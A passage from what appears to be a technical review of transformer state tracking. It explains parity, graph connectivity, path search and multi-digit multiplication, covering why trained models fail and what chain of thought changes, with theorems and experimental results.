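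The choice of question can make a task look easier than it is. Rezaee and colleagues also tested models on people standing in a line who swap places, and asked whether one person was to the left or right of another. Accuracy was no lower with five people than with three, although they had expected five to be harder. With more people, the swaps are less likely to change the order of the two being asked about, so the starting positions more often give the right answer. When they asked only about pairs whose order had changed, models that struggled with longer sequences did worse.

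In another version, people moved a given number of steps to the left or right instead of swapping. Models that wrote a chain of thought did better on this than on swaps, although it requires arithmetic. They often added up one person's moves at a time, ignoring everyone else's. Z60 allows this kind of shortcut, and the models used it when the numbers were visible in the prompt.

### Frontier models

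StateBench also tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a list. The models did well when programs only set or overwrote variables. When programs added to variables or swapped them, accuracy fell to the level of guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

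This part of StateBench doesn't test a single forward pass. The paper calls the four models reasoning models, and neither its main text nor its appendices mention turning reasoning off or limiting the number of tokens, so the models could probably reason before answering. The answers themselves also required several tokens. The results are evidence about state tracking over long inputs in general.

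The lowest reasoning setting might not have fixed this. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna at the lowest setting it accepts and asked it only to extract events from a text, while a separate register tracked the state. The model still produced a median of 3,431 reasoning tokens per 1,000-event document.

The same paper suggests what frontier models can do when they reason freely. Its main task is an S5 word problem about people who swap rooms. With high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the exact final state for all 15 documents, five each with 100, 300 and 1,000 events. This sample is too small to estimate its accuracy precisely, but open-weight models that had to answer immediately were already guessing after four swaps of four boxes.

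## Why is parity hard for transformers if one forward pass can compute it?

Parity is the smallest state-tracking problem. The string 10110010 has four ones, so its parity is even. Flipping any one of its eight bits leaves three or five ones, so every flip changes the answer. Most simple functions depend much less on single bits:

| Function | Flips that change the answer for 10110010 | Average over all strings of n bits |
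|---|---|---|
| Parity | 8 | n |
| Majority (are more than half the bits ones?) | 4 | grows like √n |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the function's average sensitivity. Parity has the highest possible value, which matters more for training than its circuit class does.

### Three different claims

People often conflate two theorems and an observation about training when they say that transformers provably cannot compute parity. One theorem is about an idealised kind of transformer, and the other is about a more realistic kind.

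Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that no transformer with hard attention, where each attention head reads exactly one position, can compute parity for inputs of every length. But real transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a softmax transformer that computes parity for strings of any length. But trained transformers usually fail on strings longer than those they trained on.

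Hahn's theorems don't directly explain why trained models fail at parity, because they are about what a transformer can represent, not what it learns in training. Recent papers still confuse the two. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), for example, cites Hahn's paper as the theoretical reason transformers generalise poorly to longer parity strings.

A large enough transformer can compute parity for any given length. The impossibility result for constant precision only takes effect on very long strings, where He and colleagues point out that accuracy on random inputs falls to chance. But trained transformers can fail on strings of eight bits.

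### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak's network has two layers. Its input is the string with an extra token in front, at position 0, where the answer appears. Let n be the number of positions, including position 0, and k the number of 1s. For 10110010, n is 9 and k is 4.

In the first attention step, every position attends equally to all positions, including itself. Attention can only average, so this gives k/n, or 4/9, instead of k. The network also gets 1/n by averaging a marker that only the extra token carries.

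The feed-forward step then compares the count with each position's own number i, which the position encoding supplies as i/n. It computes

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n

This equals 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. In the example, position 4 now holds 1/9 and the other positions hold 0.

The marked position now determines whether k is odd or even. In the second attention step, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the network subtracts the second head's output from the first's. The final score s is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. The network converts s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the parity is odd.

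Suppose the heads favour their positions so strongly that all others get no weight. There are five even positions from 0 to 8, so the second head gives position 4 a weight of 1/5. The score is −(1/5 × 1/9), or −1/45, and the probability of "odd" is 49.4 per cent, which makes the answer correct by a narrow margin.

With longer strings, the margin shrinks quickly. When n is even, the score is

s = ±2 tanh(c) / n²

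where c measures how strongly the heads prefer their positions. One factor of 1/n comes from the first averaging step, which makes the mark only 1/n high. The other comes from the last step, in which the marked position competes with about n/2 others for attention. For a string of 1,000 bits, the probability differs from one half by about one in two million.

Some decline is unavoidable in a network like this. Hahn also proved that, without layer normalisation, flipping one bit can change the output at another position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Chiang and Cholak ran their network on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it always chose the right answer, but its loss approached that of guessing.

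Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed variance, can restore the confidence. If the rescaling is exact, it enlarges even a tiny score to full size, so the loss can be arbitrarily low at every length. But actual implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the confidence decline again on long strings.

The solution is also brittle. One weight, which computes k/n, has to be exactly 1. If it is 1.001 and the string has 500 ones, the mark falls halfway between positions 500 and 501, and its two halves cancel. At 1.002, the mark is at position 501 and the answer is wrong. Chiang and Cholak varied this weight and found that the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would have great difficulty finding the right value. They also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same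 position encoding as this solution, then tried many other settings, but none learned parity.

### Why sensitive functions need sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings has this brittleness. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss until it reaches a minimum, where small adjustments no longer help. Transformers that compute parity on long strings are at very sharp minima, meaning that slightly different weights give a much higher loss.

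The argument starts from the same dilution. Since attention averages over n positions, one bit usually has only a small effect on the result. If every bit has to be able to flip the answer, later layers must magnify these small effects, either through large weights or through layer normalisation, which can divide by a very small number. The theorem makes this trade-off precise:

C · E[B²] ≥ asₙ(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

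Here asₙ(f) is the average sensitivity of the function f, B measures how much layer normalisation magnifies its input, E is the average over input strings, H is the number of attention heads, and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity, asₙ(f) is n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, whereas for majority it doesn't grow.

A network that relies on such magnification also magnifies small errors in its weights. Hahn and Rofin measure this by adding a small random change to all the weights except the position encodings and taking the average squared change in the output, called sharpness. For parity, they prove that sharpness is close to 1 or higher on long enough strings, however small the change in the weights, as long as the network is wide compared with its depth. Since the correct answer is always −1 or 1, a model that always output 0 would also have an average squared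 error of 1. So on long strings, a tiny change to the weights leaves the network unable to compute parity.

Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on random strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. For parity, sharpness increased steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness also jumped as the loss fell to zero, as expected if training had found a narrow minimum.

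This predicts poor length generalisation even if training comes very close to a solution that works at every length. The remaining error in the weights may be harmless on 20 bits but ruin the answer on 200. It also predicts that transformers will tend to learn less sensitive functions when the training data leave a choice. Hahn and Rofin trained models on part of the input-output table of random functions of ten bits, and the models learned functions that were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained to fit these learned functions also had flatter minima.

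However, the theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem. It applies to encoders, in which all positions attend to each other, while language models are decoders. It also describes the minima, not the path that training takes, so it doesn't rule out training finding a sharp one. Hahn and Rofin measured only runs that had learned their function, so some of their models did find sharp minima.

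### What trained transformers do

Experiments showed that parity was hard for transformers long before there was a good explanation. According to Hahn and Rofin, Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers struggled with parity, while recurrent networks learned it easily and handled longer strings correctly. Delétang and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers' solutions for short strings did not work on longer ones.

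In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that training can fail much earlier. They trained four-layer transformers on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 examples. On eight-bit parity with the largest training set, accuracy on the training examples was between 50 and 59 per cent in all five runs. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so the network could easily have stored every answer. The failure therefore can't be due to limited expressivity or too little data.

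But other training set-ups work better. In some of Hahn and Rofin's runs, transformers learned 25-bit parity. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a small GPT-style transformer reliably learned a 16-bit parity by training repeatedly on the same 8,000 examples. When it received fresh examples throughout training, it failed on parities of more than 10 bits. More varied data slowed learning even with a much larger training budget. A single failed experiment is therefore weak evidence about what transformers can learn.

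The results for longer strings are more consistent. Altabaa and colleagues also trained on inputs of 8 to 32 bits and tested on up to 256, using three model sizes and nine position encodings. At least one configuration generalised on majority, but none did on parity. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) found that transformers generalised well on counting and majority tasks, with accuracy on majority never below 96.8 per cent, but not on a matching parity task. Majority and parity both require adding up the ones, so the difficulty seems to lie in telling odd totals from even ones.

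*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no training algorithm can guarantee length generalisation for transformers in general, and notes that scaling up may not help in practice.

Parity's high sensitivity and its absence from C-RASP, the counting language from the section on learned methods, are both consistent with these results. The two explanations are compatible. C-RASP concerns solutions that work at every length, so it doesn't explain why a model would fail to fit eight-bit strings. Sensitivity at least suggests a problem in training, as Altabaa and colleagues argue, although Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns long strings and so doesn't strictly apply to eight bits either.

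Altabaa and colleagues also tested parities that depend on only a few bits. Their models learned these when the relevant positions were always the same, although very few runs succeeded on inputs of 64 bits or more. This supports the sensitivity account, because the task is still parity but most bits no longer affect the answer. However, the models failed when the input specified which two or three bits to use. That function also has low sensitivity, so sensitivity can't be the only obstacle. The theory applies to nine of the study's tasks, and its predictions about whether small transformers would learn them were correct for six.

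### What language models do without reasoning

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on the parity of bit strings in order of length. The model had to answer directly. It was right on all 30 strings of up to four bits, but then wrongly said that 11000 has odd parity. Guessing would get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts.

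The model may still answer longer strings correctly. Sato's measure, the zero-error horizon, is the largest size at which a model makes no mistakes, so one wrong answer among the 32 five-bit strings limits the horizon to four bits. The horizon also depends on the prompt. When Sato tried five prompts for multiplication with Qwen2.5 models, the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter model varied between 26 and 43.

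Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained models a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning disabled. None of the models solved parity at 128 bits. They didn't solve majority or retrieve the item at a given place in a list either, though small transformers trained from scratch learned both tasks. The language models therefore have a more general problem with long lists, so their failure on parity is not good evidence that sensitivity is the cause.

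Counting errors alone would be enough to make parity harder than majority. Miscounting by one always gives the wrong parity, but it affects majority only when the string is nearly balanced. Qwen3-32B counted poorly without a chain of thought in tests by He and colleagues, so it couldn't have computed parity reliably by counting. Asking a model for both the count and the parity of the same string would show how many parity errors come from miscounting.

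Tokenisation could cause errors too. Small transformers in these experiments receive each bit as a separate token, but a language model's tokeniser may merge several digits into one token. The network must then have learned how many ones each token contains before it can count them. Sato's paper reports a related result: in January 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering still often misjudged whether a short string of nested parentheses was balanced. Written reasoning should have removed any limit imposed by the network's depth, so the model may have misidentified individual characters.

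Putting spaces between the bits or replacing them with words would be a simple control for tokenisation. The coin task of He and colleagues poses parity in words, but it can't show whether tokenisation makes parity hard, because several of the models probably gave the same answer every time.

### What a chain of thought changes

With a chain of thought, a model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. For 10110010, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the chain is 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0. Each new token depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with this method even at around 300 bits. In Altabaa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with reasoning solved most tasks up to length 128, and parity is not among the exceptions they list.

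A chain of thought helps with parity mainly because it replaces one function that is hard to learn with many easy ones, whereas for A5 it provides serial depth that a single forward pass probably lacks.

The chain of thought for parity is as long as the input. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that, with hard attention, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

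Their proof fixes some of the input bits so that they capture the attention of every head. Each vector in the network then depends on only a limited number of the remaining free bits, and fixing those too determines the next token of the chain. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, repeating this step determines every token, including the answer, while many input bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer can't already be determined.

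This bound doesn't apply to softmax attention, since Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity without a chain. It may still be a reasonable guide to what trained models need. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits with chains that contained only every k-th parity. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3, so the chain could be about a third of its full length but still had to grow with the input. Each step has to combine the previous parity with k new bits, so its output is sensitive to more bits as k increases.

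Replacing the parities with dots helped much less, even with far more dots than input bits. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, and found that their chains of thought for parity grew at least in proportion to the length of the string.

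## Do failures on graph connectivity grow with path length?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. The connectivity problem is to decide whether a path of edges leads from one given node to another. Unlike parity, which depends on every bit of the input, connectivity may depend on only a few edges. It is difficult because these edges form a chain and the input can list them in any order. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. If a model fails because it has too few layers, it should do well up to a certain distance and fail beyond it.

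### Path doubling

In a chain of nine nodes, A–B–C–D–E–F–G–H–I, a search that moves along one edge per round needs eight rounds to get from A to I, but path doubling needs only three. Each node starts with a set containing its direct neighbours. In each round, it adds the sets of all the nodes already in its set. A's set reaches C after the first round, E after the second and I after the third. It can jump from C to E in the second round because C's set already reached E after the first. All nodes update at the same time, so r rounds cover a distance of 2^r.

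The same method works with a matrix M, where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise. The entry (M²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ MᵢₖMₖⱼ is positive exactly when i and j are at most two steps apart. Squaring the matrix r times gives M^(2^r), whose entries are positive exactly when the two nodes are at most 2^r steps apart.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer with on the order of log D layers can find the connected parts of any graph in which connected nodes are at most D steps apart. If a conjecture about parallel computing is true, much shallower transformers of moderate width can't do this.

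Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a fixed block of layers, repeated about log n times, solves connectivity on graphs with any number of nodes n. Each doubling of the number of nodes takes only about two more layers, so by their estimate 32 layers are enough for around a hundred nodes and 80 layers for about two billion. The proof assumes idealised attention, but it suggests that an 80-layer language model has enough depth for any graph that fits into its prompt.

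Path doubling also needs space, since a node's set can grow to include the whole graph. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) showed that other methods need only small vectors for undirected graphs. For directed graphs, whose edges can be followed in only one direction, its solution has the same logarithmic depth but needs vectors that grow faster than the square root of the input length.

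They also trained transformers on GraphQA, a benchmark of graph questions. A model with 60 million parameters answered 92.9 per cent of connectivity questions correctly after training on 1,000 examples, and 98.0 per cent after 100,000. Graph neural networks, which pass information along one edge per layer, scored between 84 and 94 per cent. All these scores are averages over all distances, so they don't show whether the errors came from pairs of nodes that were far apart.

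### Following a chain of lookups

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky tested depth with a simpler task, k-hop lookup. Each hop goes from a symbol to its most recent earlier occurrence, then one place to the right. In the string baebcabebdea, the last symbol is a. The previous a is at position 6 and is followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. The b before that one is at position 4 and is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

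Every position can find its first hop at once, and later layers can combine two jumps into one twice as long. This solves the task with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down.

The researchers trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 symbols, with k between 0 and 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8, and six for up to 16. These results are within a factor of two of what the construction allows. The attention patterns closely matched the construction's intermediate hops. Wider networks needed about the same depth.

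The reach doubled with each layer, whereas on A5 it grew more slowly between four and eight layers. One possible reason is that each model trained on every value of k, so it could learn short chains first and build longer ones from them.

Recurrent networks handled A5 with one layer but are at a disadvantage here. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that recurrent networks need either at least k layers or, for any fixed k, a state that grows in proportion to the length of the string. The chain runs backwards through text the network has already read, so a network with fewer than k layers would have to remember almost all of that text.

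### A distance limit and a shortcut

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the distance limit on graphs directly in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They mainly used a simplified transformer with no feed-forward layers, which receives one row of the matrix M for each node.

Each layer of this model can triple the distance it covers. Suppose every node has stored all nodes within distance d. Two nodes whose sets overlap are at most 2d apart. A node can attend to any node whose set overlaps with its own and copy that set, which extends another d steps, for a total of 3d. With L layers, the model can therefore solve every graph with distances up to 3^L. Ye and colleagues also proved that, if no weights are negative, every such model fails on some graph with a distance of 3^L + 1.

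The trained models came very close to this limit. A two-layer model was more than 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and a three-layer model on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Neither was reliable on pairs farther apart than its limit. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one.

However, Ye and colleagues also found failures well within the limit. They trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, and the models were nearly perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They also tested the models on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, where connected nodes are at most 9 steps apart. The models got almost none of these graphs entirely right. The models failed just as badly on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, where every node is one step from every other node in its group.

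The models had learned the shortcut of treating two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. In random graphs, such nodes usually belong to the same large component. Some training graphs contained connected pairs more than 9 steps apart. A two-layer model can only get these pairs right by using the shortcut, so training reinforced it. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, the same kind of transformer solved the chains and did better on the fully connected groups.

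Adding layers to the original models didn't help, even though three layers could cover any distance in a 20-node graph. One-layer models, which can cover 3 steps, also didn't learn a general solution when trained only on graphs with distances of up to 2. Deeper models may therefore need longer paths in their training data to benefit from the extra layers.

### Searching larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studies a harder version of the task. The model receives a directed graph without cycles, a start node and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. Difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

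Random graphs rarely require a lookahead of more than one or two. A six-layer transformer trained on such graphs did poorly at a lookahead of five, although its training data included some examples of that length. The researchers then constructed graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million of these graphs, with up to 41 nodes each, the same kind of transformer was nearly perfect.

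To find out how the model searched, they changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on. In almost all the examples they analysed, they found a form of path doubling, which they call path merging. The vector for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer expands this set by copying in the set of a node at its edge.

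The models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than the training graphs required, so they could solve these graphs without doubling the distance with each merge. This also explains why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although six doublings would cover 64 steps.

Training failed more often as the graphs got larger. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models 14 times for each maximum graph size, and almost none of the runs on the largest graphs learned the task. A lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, since eight layers of path doubling could cover 256 steps.

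Larger models didn't solve this problem. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, they reached an early plateau faster, but model size had no clear relationship to how much training a model needed to get past it.

In another experiment, models wrote out a search step by step. Three layers were then enough to learn the task at every graph size tested, but learning was still harder on larger graphs. If a lack of depth had caused the original failures, writing out the steps should have removed most of the difficulty.

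### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task on which transformers fail even though the graph is very simple. Several separate paths lead away from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. Only the first step requires a choice, because the paths don't branch after the start node.

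Language models normally learn by predicting each token of a text from the correct tokens before it. A model trained this way on this task can predict every node after the first correctly by looking up the previous node in the list of edges. It learns this quickly, and then only the first node provides a training signal for finding the right arm. Predicting that node requires tracing the whole arm back from the goal.

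The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, answered correctly after different kinds of training on 200,000 graphs. Path length is the number of nodes on each arm, including the start.

| Arms | Path length | Guessing | Next-token training | First node only | All nodes at once | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 49% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49% | 50% | 0% | 99.9% |
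| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19% | 19% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With next-token training, accuracy depended on the number of arms but not on their length. If depth were the limit, accuracy would depend on arm length instead, and 36 layers should easily be enough to trace five nodes. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained models a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, regardless of the goal.

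The "all nodes at once" condition is the best evidence that depth isn't the cause. The researchers replaced the correct path in the model's input with uninformative tokens, so the model had to work out every node from the graph alone. It solved several versions of the task almost perfectly in a single forward pass. It failed with 20 arms of five nodes, so training was probably the problem in at least some cases, though a depth limit could explain its failures with 20 nodes per arm.

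Reversing the path is a less informative control. A model that writes the path from the goal back to the start makes only one lookup per token, so the path works as a chain of thought. Success on this task shows that the model can learn the individual steps, but not that it can do them all in one pass.

Models trained to predict only the first node also failed, so the shortcut for later nodes does not fully explain the failures. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reports the same result with six-layer transformers and two million training examples. When the edges of each arm stayed in order and the question came before the graph, the models learned the full task in all 11 runs, with up to five arms. With shuffled edges, moving the question to the front made no difference. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*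 (Frydenlund, 2025) later presented several ways to train decoder-only models to solve the task.

Saparov and colleagues' best models also solved star-shaped graphs in one pass, although they were trained only to predict the next node. They trained on thousands of times more examples than Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, and many of those examples needed only a short search. A model can therefore learn from the first node alone, and short paths may make this easier by letting it learn one step before it has to combine several.

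### Distance, size and density

Language models also make more mistakes on longer paths, but this isn't good evidence of a depth limit. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested DeepSeek and OpenAI models on graphs up to 1,536 steps deep. Accuracy fell on long chains even when they had no branches. The models could write out their steps, and the reasoning models rarely reached their length limits, so the number of layers doesn't explain the decline.

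Accuracy also fell with path length in *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), which asks models for the shortest path through a graph of facts. Most of the wrong paths were too short, often because the models had invented edges, so some of these errors may come from misreading the graph.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) separates distance from graph size, using real-world graphs in long prompts. When asked whether one node could be reached from another, every model became less accurate as the distance between them increased. The size of the connected component had a weaker and less consistent effect, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 87 to 64 per cent when the component grew from 100 to 250 nodes. A depth limit would produce this pattern, but longer paths also give a model more chances to err, whether or not it writes out its steps. A better test would require a one-token answer without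 reasoning and compare models of different depths on graphs of the same size.

If depth is the limit, graph size and density should matter only when they change path lengths. Adding edges to a connected graph shortens its paths, so denser graphs should be easier. But Ye and colleagues trained transformers on random graphs and found that they failed on two fully connected groups, which are much denser than the training graphs, because the large number of neighbours triggered the shortcut.

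## What do failures at multi-digit arithmetic show?

Language models multiply long numbers badly unless they write out their steps. The circuit theorems don't predict this failure, because integer multiplication is in TC0. Like parity, multiplication is impossible at constant precision once the input is long enough, but experiments on multiplication rarely use numbers with more than about ten digits.

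### Carries and partial products

Long multiplication adds up products of single digits, column by column. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe column k with

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ/10⌋

Here sₖ is the sum of the partial products in the column, rₖ is the carry to the next column, and cₖ is a digit of the answer. This is the calculation for 347 × 586:

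| Column | Partial products | Sum | Sum with carry | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×6 | 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 7×5 + 4×8 + 3×6 | 85 | 93 | 3 | 9 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 3×8 | 44 | 53 | 3 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

The last carry becomes the first digit, so the answer is 203,342. Each digit depends on its own column and, through the carry, on every column to the right. If the last digit of 347 changes from 7 to 1, the product becomes 199,826 and all six digits change.

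A model that writes the answer from left to right has to account for all the carries before it writes the first digit, so many researchers reverse the numbers to put the units first. Even then, the written digits are a poor chain of thought because they don't record the carries. For example, a 3 in the hundreds column doesn't show that 9 was carried.

A circuit can compute each carry in a multiplication directly from the column sums, without first computing the earlier carries. If the units, tens and hundreds columns sum to 42, 80 and 85 before carrying, the carry out of the hundreds column is the number of whole thousands in 42 + 80 × 10 + 85 × 100 = 9,342, which is 9. A circuit can compute all the partial products at once, then all the column sums, then all the carries. Multiplication therefore requires combining information from many distant positions, which Bai and colleagues call long-range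 dependency, but the number of serial steps doesn't have to grow with the number of digits.

### Repeated squaring

Repeated squaring modulo a number, also called iterated squaring, is an arithmetic task that probably needs many sequential steps. Starting from r, one squares the number n times, keeping only the remainder after division by p each time, to get r^(2^n) mod p. With r = 2 and p = 23, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 12. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable large p, no parallel method is much faster than doing the n squarings one after another.

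Li and colleagues tested repeated squaring modulo a prime in 2024. The input gave a prime p and a starting number r, both below 1,000, followed by one symbol for each squaring. Models that wrote down every intermediate remainder could solve the task even with a single layer. Models trained to output the same remainders within one forward pass did much worse, especially with few layers, so the extra labels alone were not enough, as with S5.

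However, the conjecture doesn't cover this version of the task, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the cryptographic version, the modulus is the product of two large primes that only its creator knows. If p is prime, one can first reduce the exponent 2^n modulo p − 1. For five squarings with p = 23, the exponent 32 becomes 10, and 2^10 mod 23 is 12, as in the sequence above.

Because p is below 1,000, the remainders also soon repeat. A circuit could store the cycle for each of the roughly 170,000 combinations of p and r, count the squarings, and look up the answer. The tested version is therefore in TC0, so the failures without a chain of thought are consistent with a depth limit but could equally come from training.

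### Early language models

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of multiplication in language models. It found that ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55 per cent of the time and GPT-4 59 per cent. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which included most of the possible problems up to sizes such as four digits by two digits. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. The results followed the same pattern when they trained it to write out the steps of long multiplication, and when they continued training for about 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000.

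To study how the models went wrong, Dziri and colleagues represented each calculation as a graph. Its nodes are the input digits and intermediate results, and its edges show which nodes are used to compute which others. For each intermediate result, they checked how often the full calculation leading to it had appeared in the training data. These calculations had appeared much more often for questions the model got right than for those it got wrong.

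Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns they have seen instead of applying a general method. Their evidence is a correlation, which may arise partly because common partial calculations are easier, for example because they contain zeros. But another result supports their view. When GPT-3 wrote out its steps for products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't been trained on, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed a calculation with at least one mistake, so it can't have derived those answers simply by following its written steps.

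They also measured how much knowing a few input digits reduces the uncertainty about an output digit. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits remove 79 per cent of the uncertainty about its first digit. The middle digits have no such shortcut. A model can therefore get the first and last digits right without doing most of the multiplication.

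Dziri and colleagues proved that if each step has a fixed, independent chance of error, accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps. As with GSM8K, such a decline can occur without a depth limit, and they note that transformers can express all the tasks in their paper.

### Removing the written steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, showed that changing only the training can fix these failures, which shouldn't be possible if a lack of depth caused them. They first trained a model to write out the partial products, then deleted the written steps a few at a time while training continued.

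For 12 × 34, the full chain is 48 + 360, which the model writes with reversed digits as 8 4 + 0 6 3 before the answer 8 0 4. Later training stages omit the 8, then the 4, and so on until the answer directly follows the question. The model has to compute in its layers what it no longer writes out. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method, which instead trained a model to imitate the internal activations of another model that wrote its steps.

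Deng and colleagues mainly used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. They removed eight tokens in each pass through 808,000 training examples. The table shows how often the whole answer was right for two factors of equal length:

| Model | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, writes its steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
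| GPT-2 Small, trained only on answers | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, prompted to write its steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompted to answer directly | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows compare the same network with different training. Its 12 layers are enough to multiply nine-digit numbers, so the 0 per cent after ordinary training comes from learnability, not expressivity. The full chain for nine digits has 246 tokens, far more than the number of layers, so the trained model can't be repeating the written steps one layer at a time. It must do many of them in parallel. (The model still runs one forward pass per answer digit, but as the example above shows, those digits don't record the carries.)

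The method is fragile. Training failed when 16 tokens were removed per pass instead of eight, and when the chain was deleted from its end instead of its beginning. Of two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random seed, one solved the task and the other failed. At 11 digits, the model still needed some of its written steps, though its accuracy stayed above 70 per cent with part of the chain removed.

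The failure at 11 digits doesn't show that 12 layers are too few either. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-2 Small trained on a mixture of shorter and longer problems and learned products of up to 14 digits without written steps. Training on answers alone can also work better than the table suggests. MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on large amounts of arithmetic, reached 95 per cent on four-digit products and 90 per cent on five-digit ones.

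### What ordinary training misses

Bai and colleagues looked inside a smaller model trained by gradual removal and compared it with one trained only on answers. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, started from random weights, and were trained on 80,800 examples of four-digit multiplication with reversed digits. The first model got every test answer right, while the second got about 1 per cent right, although 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer model trained only on answers did no better than the second.

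The errors were in the middle of the answer. During ordinary training, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the hundreds digit, but it never learned the remaining four. When the researchers changed one input digit at a time, the model's predictions for the middle digits didn't respond to some of the input digits that the correct values depend on.

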